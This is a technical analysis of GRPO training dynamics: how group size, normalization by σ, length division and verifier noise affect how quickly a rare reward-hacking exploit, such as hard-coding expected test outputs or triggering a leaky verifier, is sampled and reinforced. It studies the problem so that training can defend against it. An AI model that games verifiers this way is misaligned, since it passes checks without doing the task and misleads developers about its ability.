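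The ratio limit compares a token's current probability with its probability when the model sampled the rollout. At the first update, every ratio is 1 and the limit has no effect. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* shows that the gradient of the clipped objective at that point is the normalized update. Many programs then make several more updates from the same rollouts. Zhang and colleagues derive that a token in a passing rollout stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio exceeds 1+ε, where ε is the clipping range and not the small constant in the denominator. A token in a failed rollout stops contributing once its ratio falls below 1−ε.

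GRPO's clipping stops a rollout with a positive advantage from pushing up a token's probability once that probability has grown by a factor of 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2 and a token in an exploit starts at a probability of 0.10, the push stops at 0.12, whether the advantage is 1 or 3.87. The larger advantage gets the token there in fewer updates, and a single large update can overshoot. The limit applies to each token separately, so if ten tokens each become 20% more likely, the whole rollout becomes about six times as likely. After the next round of sampling, the limit is measured from the new probabilities.

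Rollout length also affects the update. The original GRPO objective divides each rollout's summed token scores by its length, so the identity holds if "score" means this per-token average. This gives each token more weight in a short rollout than in a long one. At the same advantage, each token of an exploit that prints a hard-coded answer in 200 tokens gets 20 times the weight of each token in one that takes 4,000. Dai and colleagues describe a common alternative that divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so all tokens get equal weight for a given advantage.

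With partial credit, the update is no longer a single contrast between passes and failures, but it is still bounded. Because the advantages sum to zero, *SALT* (2026) can rewrite the update in terms of how far each score lies from the group's mean score, and it then bounds the update's length with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. When advantages are divided by the population standard deviation, their mean square is 1, so the inequality implies that the update in any direction is at most the standard deviation of the group's scores in that direction, however rare the reward.

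Training code often clips the gradient norm after averaging over all groups. If the norm exceeds a set threshold, clipping scales the whole gradient down to that threshold. Every group's contribution shrinks by the same factor, so a lone exploit keeps its share of the update but changes the model less.

The optimizer, usually Adam or AdamW, then rescales the gradient again by dividing each parameter's recent average gradient by the gradient's recent typical size. If every group in every batch had a lone pass, normalization would make all gradients about 4.1 times as long for G = 16, and Adam would remove nearly all of that difference. Normalization still changes how much each group counts relative to the others. Suppose half the groups in a batch have a lone pass among 16, the other half split evenly, and the contrast between passing and failing rollouts is equally long in every group. The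 lone-pass groups then supply 33% of the summed gradient length with normalization and 19% without it.

Ge, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, describe the division by σ as an adaptive gradient that rescales each prompt separately. On this account, it should help when reward variance differs between prompts. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, normalizing per prompt beat both no normalization and a single normalization across all prompts. The gains appeared in the middle of training, when the variances diverged. At 7 billion parameters, the schemes were statistically indistinguishable.

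## Group size, the chance of sampling a rare exploit, and the average push on it

GRPO can reinforce an exploit only if the model samples it. A larger group is more likely to contain a rare exploit, but a lone exploit has less effect on a larger group's update. On balance, the average push on a rare exploit grows roughly with the square root of the group size if training divides advantages by σ, and hardly changes otherwise.

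### The chance that a group contains an exploit

Suppose each rollout on a prompt is an exploit with probability p. The chance that a rollout is not an exploit is 1−p. The G rollouts in a group are separate draws from the same model, so the chance that none of them is an exploit is (1−p)^G. The chance that the group contains at least one is therefore

1 − (1−p)^G.

| Exploit probability p | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
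|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |

When Gp is well below 1, the chance of sampling an exploit is close to Gp, so doubling the group size nearly doubles it. At p = 1%, going from 16 to 64 rollouts multiplies the chance by only 3.2, because the larger group often contains several exploits.

When an exploit with a probability of 0.1% appears in a group of 16, it is the only one 99% of the time, so it nearly always gets the maximum advantage of 3.87. With a probability of 1% and a group size of 64, 28% of the groups that contain an exploit have two or more.

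To have a 95% chance of sampling an exploit at least once, the model needs N rollouts such that (1−p)^N = 0.05, where p is the exploit's probability per rollout. For small p, N is about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. An exploit with a probability of 1% therefore takes about 300 rollouts, and one with a probability of 0.1% takes about 3,000, or 188 groups of 16.

Training rarely samples a single prompt that often. If a run visits a prompt ten times with 16 rollouts each time, the chance of sampling a 0.1% exploit on that prompt at least once is 15%. But many exploits, such as hard-coding the expected outputs of visible tests, work on more than one prompt. If each rollout has a 0.1% chance of using such an exploit, one pass through 1,000 prompts with 16 rollouts per prompt produces 16 exploits on average.

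By the same rule, if none of N rollouts is an exploit, p is probably below 3/N but may not be zero. For example, if 64 rollouts on one prompt include no exploit, the exploit probability could still be 4%.

### Silent groups

For a prompt with pass rate p, the probability of a silent group, in which all rollouts pass or all fail, is

p^G + (1−p)^G.

If a prompt is unsolvable and the model finds an exploit in 0.1% of rollouts, 98.4% of groups of 16 contain only failures. Every rollout in such a group gets the same reward, so the rewards make the exploit neither more nor less likely. The group can still change the model if the training objective penalizes drift from the reference model, since that penalty does not depend on rewards.

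Silent groups are common on ordinary training data too. Bay and Yearick calculated how often they would occur on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 math problems. For each problem, the dataset records how many of 64 attempts by Llama-3.1-8B were correct.

| Group size G | Silent groups on Big-Math |
|---|---|
| 4 | 59% |
| 8 | 44% |
| 16 | 32% |
| 32 | 23% |
| 64 | 17% |

They checked the formula by drawing groups from the 64 recorded attempts and got 43% for groups of 8 and 30% for groups of 16.

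Bay and Yearick call 11.2% of the problems silent at every group size because the model solved them in either none (4.0% of problems) or all (7.2%) of its 64 attempts. This assumes that the recorded pass rate is the true one. A problem with a true pass rate of 1% has a 53% chance of producing no passes in 64 attempts, and one with a pass rate of 0.1% has a 94% chance. Some of the problems the model never solved could therefore still produce a pass, through a correct solution or an exploit, in a long enough run.

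Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* that 40.2% of prompts never produced a correct rollout during an entire GRPO run with Llama-3.2-3B. The share was 10.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.3% for Qwen3-4B, which had already had extensive training in mathematics. They point out that when p is small, the chance of a mixed group is about Gp, so training stalls on prompts where Gp is far below 1.

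In another experiment, Liao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B only on about 4,500 very hard prompts, in groups of 32. Without hints, accuracy on benchmarks fell during training, which they attribute to overfitting on the few prompts the model could solve. When every rollout fails in nearly all groups, the few groups with a pass determine the whole update. A few exploits could also do the most damage in this situation, although the experiment did not look for any.

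Replacing silent groups with mixed ones, as DAPO does, increases the number of exploits per update. On Big-Math with groups of 8, 44% of groups are silent, so filling the batch requires sampling about 1.8 times as many groups. Groups containing a rare exploit are mixed, so the filter keeps them, and the expected number of exploits per batch rises by the same factor.

### A larger group is not a larger budget

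If a developer raises G from 8 to 64 and keeps the same number of prompts per step, the model finds more exploits mainly because it writes eight times as many rollouts.

For a fixed number of rollouts per step, group size doesn't affect the chance of sampling an exploit, as long as the probability p that a rollout is an exploit is the same for every prompt. With 256 rollouts per step and p = 0.1%, the chance of at least one exploit in the batch is 1 − 0.999^256, or 22.6%, whether the batch is 32 groups of 8, 16 groups of 16 or 4 groups of 64. Group size does change the advantage a lone exploit gets, which is 2.65 in a group of 8, 3.87 in a group of 16 and 7.94 in a group of 64.

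If p differs by prompt, the split does matter. Suppose an exploit works on only one prompt in 100, and the model finds it there 10% of the time. The average probability is still 0.1%, and a batch of 256 rollouts still contains 0.256 exploits on average, but they are now clustered on the prompts where the exploit works.

| Split of 256 rollouts | Chance of an exploit, p = 0.1% on every prompt | Chance of an exploit, p = 10% on 1 prompt in 100 |
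|---|---|---|
| 32 groups of 8 | 22.6% | 16.7% |
| 16 groups of 16 | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| 4 groups of 64 | 22.6% | 3.9% |

A batch with more prompts is more likely to include the vulnerable one. A batch of four prompts usually misses it, but when that prompt is included, its group of 64 rollouts contains about six exploits. If the rollout budget is fixed and some prompts are more vulnerable than others, small groups therefore produce exploits in more training steps, while large groups produce several at a time in fewer steps.

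Pass rates for answers that don't do the task vary a great deal between prompts. In *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) sorted about 7,400 problems from the MATH dataset by the form of their answers and calculated how often a random guess would be right. The rate is 4.76% (1 in 21) for the 24% of problems whose answer is a whole number from −10 to 10, and 0.50% for the 23% whose answer is another whole number from −100 to 100. For the 21% whose answer is an algebraic expression, it is effectively zero. If all 16 rollouts in a group were random guesses, the chance of at least one pass would be 54% at the 4.76% rate and 8% at the 0.50% rate. These figures are illustrations, since a model does not guess uniformly, but they show that a single average for the dataset would be misleading.

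Weak test suites can make the vulnerability much more widespread. In the training runs described in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), 8.82% of the rollouts rewarded by a leaky set of programming tests were false passes, meaning that a stricter test suite rejected them. Close to half of these programs were actually wrong, and the rest were rejected for other reasons, such as faulty strict tests that rejected acceptable code. Of the tasks audited, 94.3% had at least one rewarded program that was actually wrong. The calculation that uses the same p for every prompt is a better guide to a verifier like this, while the clustered calculation is better for a flaw that affects only a few prompts.

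### The average push in a one-parameter model

A simple model combines the chance of sampling an exploit with the size of the resulting update. Suppose a single number θ controls the model's behavior on a prompt, and the probability of the exploit is p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so increasing θ makes the exploit more likely. The score of an exploit is 1−p and the score of any other rollout is −p, so the difference between them is always 1. By the identity from the previous section, one group's update to θ is σ with normalization and σ² without it.

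The average push is the average of this update over all the groups the model might sample, including silent ones, which contribute zero. With normalization, Bay and Yearick write it as a sum over the possible pass counts:

average push = Σ P(k) × √(k(G−k)) / G,

where P(k) is the binomial probability of k passes among G rollouts.

When Gp is well below 1, groups with two or more exploits are too rare to matter. A group has one exploit with probability of about Gp, and its update is √(G−1)/G. Multiplying the two gives

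average push ≈ p√(G−1) with normalization.

Without normalization, the average push is the average of σ², the variance of the rewards within the group. The variance of one pass or fail result is p(1−p), and the average variance within a group, with divisor G, is smaller by a factor of (G−1)/G. So

average push = p(1−p)(G−1)/G without normalization.

The second formula is exact for any p. The approximation p√(G−1) is good at p = 0.1% but not at p = 1% with 64 rollouts, where it gives 0.079 instead of the exact 0.067. The table uses the exact sum.

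| p | Group size G | Average push with normalization | Average push without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 0.0026 | 0.0009 | 3.0 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 0.0039 | 0.0009 | 4.1 |
| 0.1% | 64 | 0.0078 | 0.0010 | 7.9 |
| 1% | 8 | 0.0258 | 0.0087 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 16 | 0.0370 | 0.0093 | 4.0 |
| 1% | 64 | 0.0667 | 0.0097 | 6.8 |

A group of 64 rollouts is nearly eight times as likely as a group of 8 to include an exploit that appears in 0.1% of rollouts. Without advantage normalization, the update when the exploit is sampled is about seven times smaller in the larger group, so the average push on it barely changes. With normalization, the update is only 2.7 times smaller, so the average push roughly triples.

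This average is per group, but it also applies to a run with a fixed number of rollouts per step. Halving the number of prompts in a batch makes each prompt half as likely to appear, but doubles its weight in the batch average when it does. The average push on a prompt per training step therefore depends on G and not on the number of prompts in the batch. With 256 rollouts per step, 4 groups of 64 push a 0.1% exploit three times as hard on average as 32 groups of 8. Without normalization, they push it only 12% harder. The push from 4 large groups also varies much more from step to step, since most steps include no vulnerable prompt if only a few prompts are vulnerable.

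### The ceiling on the push

The average push does not keep growing as √G forever. The average of a square root is never larger than the square root of the average, so the average of σ is at most the square root of the average of σ²:

average push with normalization ≤ √(p(1−p)(G−1)/G) < √(p(1−p)).

As the group grows, the average push rises toward a limit of √(p(1−p)), which is 0.0316 at p = 0.1% and 0.0995 at p = 1%. Without normalization, the limit is p(1−p), or 0.0010 and 0.0099 for the same values of p, and groups of ordinary size nearly reach it.

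At the group sizes used in practice, the average push on a rare exploit is far below the normalized ceiling. At p = 0.1%, a group of 16 reaches 12% of the ceiling and a group of 64 reaches 25%. Bay and Yearick calculate that reaching 95% of it takes a group of 11 for a prompt with a pass rate of 50%, 36 at 10% and 69 at 5%. Their approximate formula gives about 2,500 at 0.1%, and they note that it underestimates the required size for very low pass rates.

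For an exploit that occurs in 0.1% of rollouts, normalization makes the push 32 times as strong in the limit of very large groups, but only 4.1 times as strong in a group of 16. Statements about how strongly GRPO favors rare successes often rely on the large-group limit, so they exaggerate the effect on a rare exploit at the group sizes people use.

### How long a rare exploit takes to become common

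The same model gives a rough idea of how quickly an exploit could spread. This unpublished toy calculation treats each prompt as separate, so learning the exploit on one prompt doesn't affect the others, and it replaces the random updates with their average.

Let η be the learning rate, the amount by which training multiplies the update before adding it to θ. A small increase in θ raises p by p(1−p) times that increase. In the large-group limit, each update therefore changes p by about

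η × [p(1−p)]^(3/2) with normalization,

η × [p(1−p)]² without it.

While p is small, 1−p is close to 1, and the number of updates needed to go from p₀ to p₁ is

2(1/√p₀ − 1/√p₁)/η with normalization,

(1/p₀ − 1/p₁)/η without it.

An exploit takes 57/η updates on that prompt to go from 0.1% to 10% under the first formula, and 990/η under the second. Keeping the factor 1−p raises these figures slightly, to 58/η and 1,000/η. Normalization makes the exploit spread about 17 times as fast in this limit.

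At ordinary group sizes the difference is much smaller. The table gives the number of updates, from numerical integration of the exact averages.

| Group size G | Updates with normalization | Updates without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 380/η | 1,140/η | 3.0 |
| 16 | 260/η | 1,070/η | 4.1 |
| 64 | 140/η | 1,020/η | 7.4 |
| Large-group limit | 58/η | 1,000/η | 17 |

While Gp is well below 1, normalization has about the same effect as multiplying the learning rate on this prompt by √G. Most of the updates happen while the exploit is still rare, because a rarely sampled exploit is rarely reinforced. Without normalization, doubling p from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about half of all the updates.

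The updates are less even than the averages suggest. With p = 0.1% and G = 16, only about one group in 63 contains an exploit, and θ does not change in the others. If η is 1, a lone exploit raises θ by 0.242, which multiplies p by 1.27, so three of these updates double it. Without normalization, each update multiplies p by only 1.06, and doubling takes 12. Whether a run learns the exploit early can therefore depend on how soon it happens to sample the first few.

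The η in this model doesn't correspond to the learning rate in a training configuration, because a language model has billions of parameters, the length of the score vector varies, and an optimizer such as Adam rescales the updates. The absolute numbers of updates therefore mean little, and the ratios are only a guide. Treating prompts as separate probably makes the spread look too slow, since a trick learned on one programming problem may well work on others. Limits on update size, and honest solutions on prompts the model can partly solve, would slow the spread.

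Bay and Yearick's simulation uses a similar model, with initial pass rates taken from Big-Math. After 150 steps with groups of 8, the quarter of prompts that started out hardest averaged a pass rate of 0.99 with normalization and 0.88 without. A version that resampled silent groups was fastest but needed 3.5 times as many rollouts. The simulation does not distinguish honest passes from exploits, so normalization speeds the spread of either one on the hardest prompts. This report covers SimHack's training runs, which test rare exploits in actual language models, with the other experiments on group size.

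### Correlation between rollouts in a group

All of these calculations assume that the rollouts in a group pass or fail independently. This is correct for a fixed prompt, a fixed model and a verifier that always gives the same verdict on the same answer, because the model samples each rollout separately. Results within a group can still look correlated because the model passes some prompts more often than others, and they can actually be correlated if the rollouts share some randomness from outside the model.

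In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, Xin (2026) studied 24,998 groups of eight answers that Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, wrote to mathematics problems. Verifier errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53, so eight rollouts give only as much information about the error rate as 1.7 independent ones (8/(1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7). About 65% of the groups were silent, compared with the 9% to 10% expected if every prompt had the same pass rate.

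Xin pooled groups from easy and hard prompts and says that differences in difficulty alone could produce such a correlation, so these figures do not show that rollouts on a single prompt depend on each other. In the earlier example, where an exploit works 10% of the time on one prompt in 100 and never on the others, the pooled correlation between rollouts in a group is 0.10, even though each rollout is an independent draw. Xin also computed the errors from the verdicts of rule-based checkers, not from human judgments, which makes it harder to separate verifier errors from wrong answers. The results do show that a single average pass rate predicts silent groups poorly. To estimate the chance of sampling an exploit, a developer should apply the formula to each prompt and then average the results.

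The correlation also varied with the form of the answer. It was close to zero for answers with unit labels and 0.69 for answers with square roots. If false passes cluster similarly, an exploit that depends on a particular answer format would appear on a minority of prompts, but repeatedly within those prompts' groups. Xin did not measure false passes separately.

Shared randomness has a more direct effect. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, trained a 2-billion-parameter model to use tools in a simulated back office, where it handled orders, refunds and support tickets. In some runs, the grader wrongly failed a correct rollout with probability q = 10%. If all eight rollouts in a group are correct, such errors create a difference in rewards with probability

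1 − (1−q)^G − q^G.

If the grader wrongly fails each correct rollout independently with probability q, a group of eight correct rollouts has differing rewards with probability 1 − (1 − q)^8 − q^8. This is 15% at q = 2%, 34% at q = 5% and 57% at q = 10%. The last term removes the groups in which the grader fails every rollout, since their rewards are also equal. At q = 10%, Sakib measured 55.8% in training, close to the predicted 57.0%. When grading errors were shared across each group, none of the 3,989 all-correct groups had differing rewards, because the grader failed either every rollout in a group or none.

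Sakib considers verifier errors that turn correct answers into failures, but the same formula gives the chance of a mixed group when errors turn failures into passes. If all eight rollouts fail and the verifier wrongly passes each one independently with probability q, that chance is also 57% at q = 10%. A single false pass among eight gets an advantage of +2.47 with the sample standard deviation, the opposite of the −2.47 that Sakib calculates for a single false failure. If the verifier makes the same error on all eight rollouts, the advantages are all zero.

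*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier noise, points out that a model can learn to trigger a systematic error but not a random one. A random false pass gets a large advantage and pushes the model toward whatever that rollout happened to contain. Different false passes push in different directions, and the pushes cancel on average because the average score is zero. A rollout that finds an exploit gets the same advantage, but the pushes from different finds point in the same direction. The p in the average-push calculations should therefore count only passes with a common cause that the model can learn to repeat.

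Sakib's training results are consistent with this. On a clean test, models trained with independent grading errors solved 88.0% of the tasks, those trained with shared errors solved 89.4%, and those trained with no errors solved 89.9%. Learning speed differed by 0.003 between shared and independent errors on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from −0.029 to 0.033. The comparison used three random seeds per setup and is too imprecise to rule out a modest effect.

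Because of this distinction, a verifier's average error rate is also a limited guide to exploits. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models GRPO as a flow of probability between good and bad answers, much like the toy calculation above, and concludes that training moves toward correct answers as long as the verifier passes them more often than wrong ones. But a verifier that passes only 0.1% of wrong answers overall can still pass one particular trick every time. On a prompt where the model can't reach a correct answer, that trick is the only thing GRPO can reinforce, however low the average error rate is.

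In other runs, Sakib made the tools fail at random. When the rollouts in a group shared the same pattern of failures, they all received the same reward in 52% to 54% of groups, compared with about 13% when the failures were independent.

*Marginally Correct Tool Caches Can Reverse Group-Normalized Policy Updates* (Gupta, 2026) shows that the normalized update can reverse direction when rollouts in a group share the same random outcome. Some training systems store the result of a tool call and reuse it when another rollout makes the same call. If the tool's answer is random, each rollout still gets a result with the right probabilities, but all the rollouts in a group that make the call get the same one.

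Gupta's example has two actions. Action A always earns 0.9. Action B calls the tool and earns 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so A is better on average. The model picks each action half the time.

| Group size G | Normalized update toward B, separate results | Normalized update toward B, shared result | Centered update toward B, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +0.112 | +0.278 | −0.022 |
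| 16 | +0.006 | +0.290 | −0.023 |
| 64 | −0.079 | +0.298 | −0.025 |

With a shared tool result, B beats A by 0.1 in 80% of groups and loses by 0.9 in the other 20%. Dividing by σ removes the size of the gap, so each group counts only as a win or a loss, and training favors B because it wins more often. Larger groups don't help, because 64 rollouts that share one tool result still contain only one random draw from the tool. The variance of a group's update also stays above a fixed level however large the group is, though averaging over many separate groups reduces it. Subtracting the mean without dividing by σ keeps the average update pointing toward A, whether or not the rollouts share a result.

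Even when tool results are not shared, the normalized update points the wrong way in small groups, so sharing is not the only cause of the problem. Gupta trained no language model and does not estimate how common tools with random output are. But in a test of an existing caching system with scripted rollouts, 16 calls to a tool with varying output returned 16 copies of the first result. The system's designers assume that tools always give the same output for the same input, which was not true of this tool.

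For a rare exploit, luck shared by a whole group affects how passes are spread across groups more than how many there are. Suppose the model tries a trick in 20% of its rollouts, and the trick works only when the test machine is in an unusual state, which happens for one group in 200. The average pass rate is 0.1%. If the state varied independently by rollout, 1.6% of groups of 16 would contain a pass. When the whole group shares the state, only 0.5% do, but those groups average about three passes each. In the other 99.5% of groups, every rollout fails, so every advantage is zero and training does nothing to discourage the trick.

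## The Dr. GRPO objection to difficulty weighting, and the replies

In groups of 16, dividing advantages by σ makes the average push on a rare exploit about four times as strong. Liu and colleagues left this division out of Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right") because, they argue, it gives whole questions the wrong weight, whether or not the passes on them are honest. Later authors agree with the mathematics but disagree about whether the weighting does harm.

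### The argument against dividing by σ

Liu and colleagues take the goal of training to be maximizing the model's expected reward, averaged over the training questions. Under that goal, each rollout's weight should be its reward minus a baseline, without dividing by the group's standard deviation.

GRPO's advantage is therefore the correct weight multiplied by 1/σ. If σ were the same for every question, the multiplier would only change the learning rate. But in a group of 16, the multiplier is 2 when eight rollouts pass and 4.1 when one or fifteen pass, so questions that the model almost always fails or almost always passes get more weight than they have in the training objective. Liu and colleagues call this a question-level difficulty bias. They note that reinforcement learning code often normalizes advantages, but usually by one standard deviation for the whole batch, which scales all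 questions equally.

The reasoning is sound if you accept the goal, but the goal is open to dispute. A developer who values a first solution to a hard question above a small gain on a medium one wants unequal weights. "Bias" here means, in the statistical sense, that the update does not on average follow the gradient of the expected reward. Only experiments can show whether the trained model ends up worse.

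### A short exploit among long failures

The other objection is to the division by response length, which gives each token of a short rollout more weight. This favors shorter answers among passes. It also penalizes each token of a long failure less than each token of a short one, so the model drifts toward longer wrong answers.

Suppose an exploit prints a hard-coded answer in 200 tokens, and the other 15 rollouts are honest attempts that each fail after 4,000 tokens. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead of the rollout's length, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, here 4,000. The table gives the weight on each token, multiplied by 4,000.

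| Rule | Each token of the exploit | Each token of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.5 | −0.26 |
| GRPO without the division by σ | 18.8 | −0.06 |
| GRPO without the division by length | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.94 | −0.06 |

Each token of the exploit gets about 83 times as much weight under GRPO as under Dr. GRPO, with a factor of 20 from the length term and 4.1 from dividing by σ. For a short exploit, the length term can therefore matter more than the normalization. The length term would instead reduce the weight of an exploit longer than the honest attempts, though a rollout that skips the work is probably more often short.

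This division is older than GRPO. Liu and colleagues found it in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, including TRL and verl. They speculate that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where texts fill a window of fixed length, so dividing by length only divides by a constant.

### What the Dr. GRPO experiments compared

Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on questions from the MATH dataset, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. Answers grew longer in both runs as the reward rose. With GRPO they kept growing after the reward had nearly stopped improving, while Dr. GRPO limited their length. The Dr. GRPO model's wrong answers on five mathematics benchmarks were much shorter than the GRPO model's. In a comparison on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining, GRPO also led to runaway answer length, and Dr. GRPO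 greatly reduced it. The claimed benefit is fewer tokens at about the same accuracy.

Both comparisons remove the division by length and the division by σ together, and no run removes only the division by σ. Wrong answers got shorter, as one would expect from dropping the division by length, so the experiments support that half of the objection. The half about σ rests on the derivation.

The paper's best-known result is a 7-billion-parameter model, trained with Dr. GRPO in 27 hours on eight A100 GPUs, that scored 43.3% on AIME 2024. The paper has no GRPO run with the same base model, prompt template and questions for comparison. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the score means 13 correct answers, against 8 for SimpleRL-Zero-7B, a comparable model from another group. On the 500-problem MATH test, PRIME-Zero-7B scored 83.8%, against 80.0% for the Dr. GRPO model. *A Minimalist Approach to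 LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) left AIME 2024 out of its evaluation because the trends on so few problems were too noisy. The result shows that training without either division can work well, but not that dividing by σ does damage.

### The objectives behind the two rules

*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2026) works out which quantity each rule increases. The result follows from the fact that a group's update is σ times the difference between the mean score of the passes and the mean score of the failures, or σ² times that difference without normalization.

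In a very large group, the share of passes equals the pass rate p. The gradient of p is the sum of π∇log π over all passing rollouts. Dividing by p turns this sum into an average, so the mean score of a pass is ∇p/p. Since the average score over all rollouts is zero, the mean score of a failure is −∇p/(1−p). The contrast is

∇p/p + ∇p/(1−p) = ∇p / (p(1−p)).

In the same limit σ² is p(1−p), so the updates are

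with normalization: √(p(1−p)) × ∇p/(p(1−p)) = ∇p/√(p(1−p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p),

without normalization: p(1−p) × ∇p/(p(1−p)) = ∇p.

Dr. GRPO therefore raises the average pass rate, and GRPO raises the average of 2 arcsin √p. GRPO weights a small gain in the pass rate p by 1/√(p(1−p)), which is 2 at 50%, 4.6 at 5% or 95%, and 10 at 1%. Under GRPO, an improvement from 1% to 5% counts about three times as much as one from 50% to 54%.

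Both objectives are highest when every rollout passes, because the arcsine rises with p. They differ in the order in which the model learns, and in which prompts take priority when improving on one makes the model worse on another. On a prompt the model cannot solve, spreading an exploit from 0.1% to 10% of rollouts raises the arcsine objective by 18% of its full range, compared with 10% for the plain pass rate.

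Statisticians have long used the arcsine of a proportion because its sampling error hardly depends on the proportion, unlike that of the proportion itself. Thrampoulidis and colleagues mention this connection but leave open whether it makes training more stable. Their result assumes the limit of large groups, one update per batch of rollouts, and no clipping or drift penalty.

### More weight but smaller steps

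Hard prompts can get extra weight even though evenly split groups move the model most, as shown by the factors that multiply the contrast in a group of 16.

| Rule | One pass in 16 | Eight passes in 16 | Lone-pass factor as a share of the even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| With normalization (σ) | 0.242 | 0.5 | 48% |
| Without normalization (σ²) | 0.059 | 0.25 | 23% |

The evenly split group ranks above the lone-pass group under either rule, but normalization roughly halves the lone-pass group's disadvantage. In this sense, GRPO gives hard prompts more weight than Dr. GRPO does. GRPO's large weight at low pass rates multiplies ∇p, which tends to be small there. In a model with one parameter per prompt, ∇p is p(1−p), so the product is √(p(1−p)), and the step shrinks as the pass rate approaches zero.

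This also explains why Dai, Ji and colleagues object that GRPO updates too little on hard questions, while Liu and colleagues object that it weights them too heavily. Dai and colleagues compare GRPO's updates on hard questions with its updates on evenly split ones, and Liu and colleagues compare GRPO with the gradient of the pass rate.

Bay and Yearick estimated how much training signal the division shifts toward extreme prompts on Big-Math, meaning those with pass rates below 10% or above 90%. In the large-group limit, extreme prompts receive 13.9% of the total gradient under Dr. GRPO and 24.7% under GRPO. Medium prompts, with pass rates from 40% to 60%, receive 22.8% under Dr. GRPO and 17.5% under GRPO.

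In their simulated training run with groups of 8, the share of extreme prompts was 14.3% under Dr. GRPO and 17.0% under GRPO. The shift is 2.7 percentage points instead of 10.8, mainly because small groups on extreme prompts usually get identical rewards and so produce no gradient. At a pass rate of 5%, 66% of groups of 8 contain no pass, and normalization has no effect on them.

### Difficulty weighting grows with group size

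In a mixed group of any size, the expected contrast is ∇p/(p(1−p)), whatever the pass count. The average weight on a gain in pass rate is therefore the average σ, counting silent groups as zero, divided by p(1−p). The table gives this weight for normalized advantages.

| Pass rate | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 128 | Large-group limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.73 | 2.61 | 3.73 | 8.26 | 10.05 |
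| 5% | 1.71 | 2.47 | 3.27 | 4.49 | 4.59 |
| 50% | 1.62 | 1.86 | 1.93 | 1.99 | 2.00 |

Without normalization, the weight is (G−1)/G at every pass rate. The objection depends on how much the weight varies within each column, since a uniform factor only rescales the update. With normalization, a prompt with a 1% pass rate gets 7% more weight than one with a 50% pass rate in groups of 4. It gets 1.4 times as much in groups of 8, 1.9 times in groups of 16 and 4.2 times in groups of 128.

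Groups of two or three have no difficulty weighting, because at either size every mixed group has the same σ. As the pass rate approaches zero, the weight approaches √(G−1), the advantage of a lone pass.

The bias that Liu and colleagues describe is therefore mild in the small groups that many researchers use and strong in groups of 64 or more. An experiment with small groups provides little evidence of what normalization does in large ones.

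### How honest passes shrink an exploit's advantage

The argument applies to exploits because σ depends on every pass in the group, honest or not. In a group of 16 rollouts, an exploit gets an advantage of +1 if seven honest rollouts also pass, and +3.87 if it is the only pass.

The number of honest passes varies from group to group. The table therefore gives the average advantage of a single exploit in a group of 16 when each of the other 15 rollouts passes honestly with the probability in the left column.

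| Honest pass rate | Exploit's advantage, normalized | Exploit's advantage, centered |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.87 | 0.94 |
| 5% | 3.10 | 0.89 |
| 25% | 1.65 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| 90% | 0.28 | 0.09 |

Under both rules the exploit gains less as honest solutions become more common, but the drop is steeper with normalization. With normalization, an exploit on an unsolvable prompt gets four times the advantage of an exploit on a half-solved prompt, compared with twice under Dr. GRPO. The honest passes in the group also pull the model toward solving the problem.

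Raising the honest pass rate from zero to 25% cuts the exploit's normalized advantage by more than half, with no change to the verifier. So the same flaw in a test suite is much more dangerous on prompts beyond the model's ability than on prompts it can partly solve. A developer could reduce the danger by leaving out the hardest prompts, but would also lose any honest successes the model might have found there.

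When only 5% of rollouts pass honestly, difficulty weighting boosts those passes as much as it boosts an exploit. Whether the weighting helps or hurts on a given prompt therefore depends on how many of the rare passes are honest, which can't be determined from the rewards.

### Normalization as a step size

Ge and colleagues defend the division by arguing that it gives each question a suitable step size. The safe length of a step depends on curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the objective changes as the parameters move. A long step can overshoot when the curvature is high, so a common rule sets the step size to one divided by the curvature.

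They prove that, at the current parameters, the curvature of a question's pass rate p is at most a constant times p(1−p). A training step moves away from those parameters, so they also show that the curvature is at most a constant times σ within a neighborhood whose radius is proportional to σ. Dividing the update by σ therefore scales each question's step to match this bound. Questions with pass rates near 0% or 100% have nearly flat objectives, so they can take larger steps.

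The proof uses a simplified model with exact gradients, one correct answer per question, and question gradients that don't overlap. In this model, the upper bound on GRPO's remaining gradient equals the unnormalized rule's bound multiplied by 2.5 times the average σ. Since σ is at most 0.5, this factor can be as high as 1.25, and normalization improves the bound only if the average σ is below 0.4. The average is usually below 0.4 once the model solves many prompts almost always or almost never. A better bound also doesn't guarantee faster training, because either rule may perform better than its bound.

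The assumption about overlap matters most for the dispute with Liu and colleagues. If the gradients of different questions don't overlap, extra weight on one question doesn't harm the others, and the difficulty bias only changes how fast the model improves on each question. If they do overlap, the weights help determine which question the update favors when two pull the model in different directions. Ge and colleagues measured the overlap during a run and found the gradients nearly orthogonal at the start but increasingly coupled later, so their defense is strongest early in training. They also found that estimated curvature had a correlation of 0.41 with reward variance within the same checkpoint and near zero between different checkpoints.

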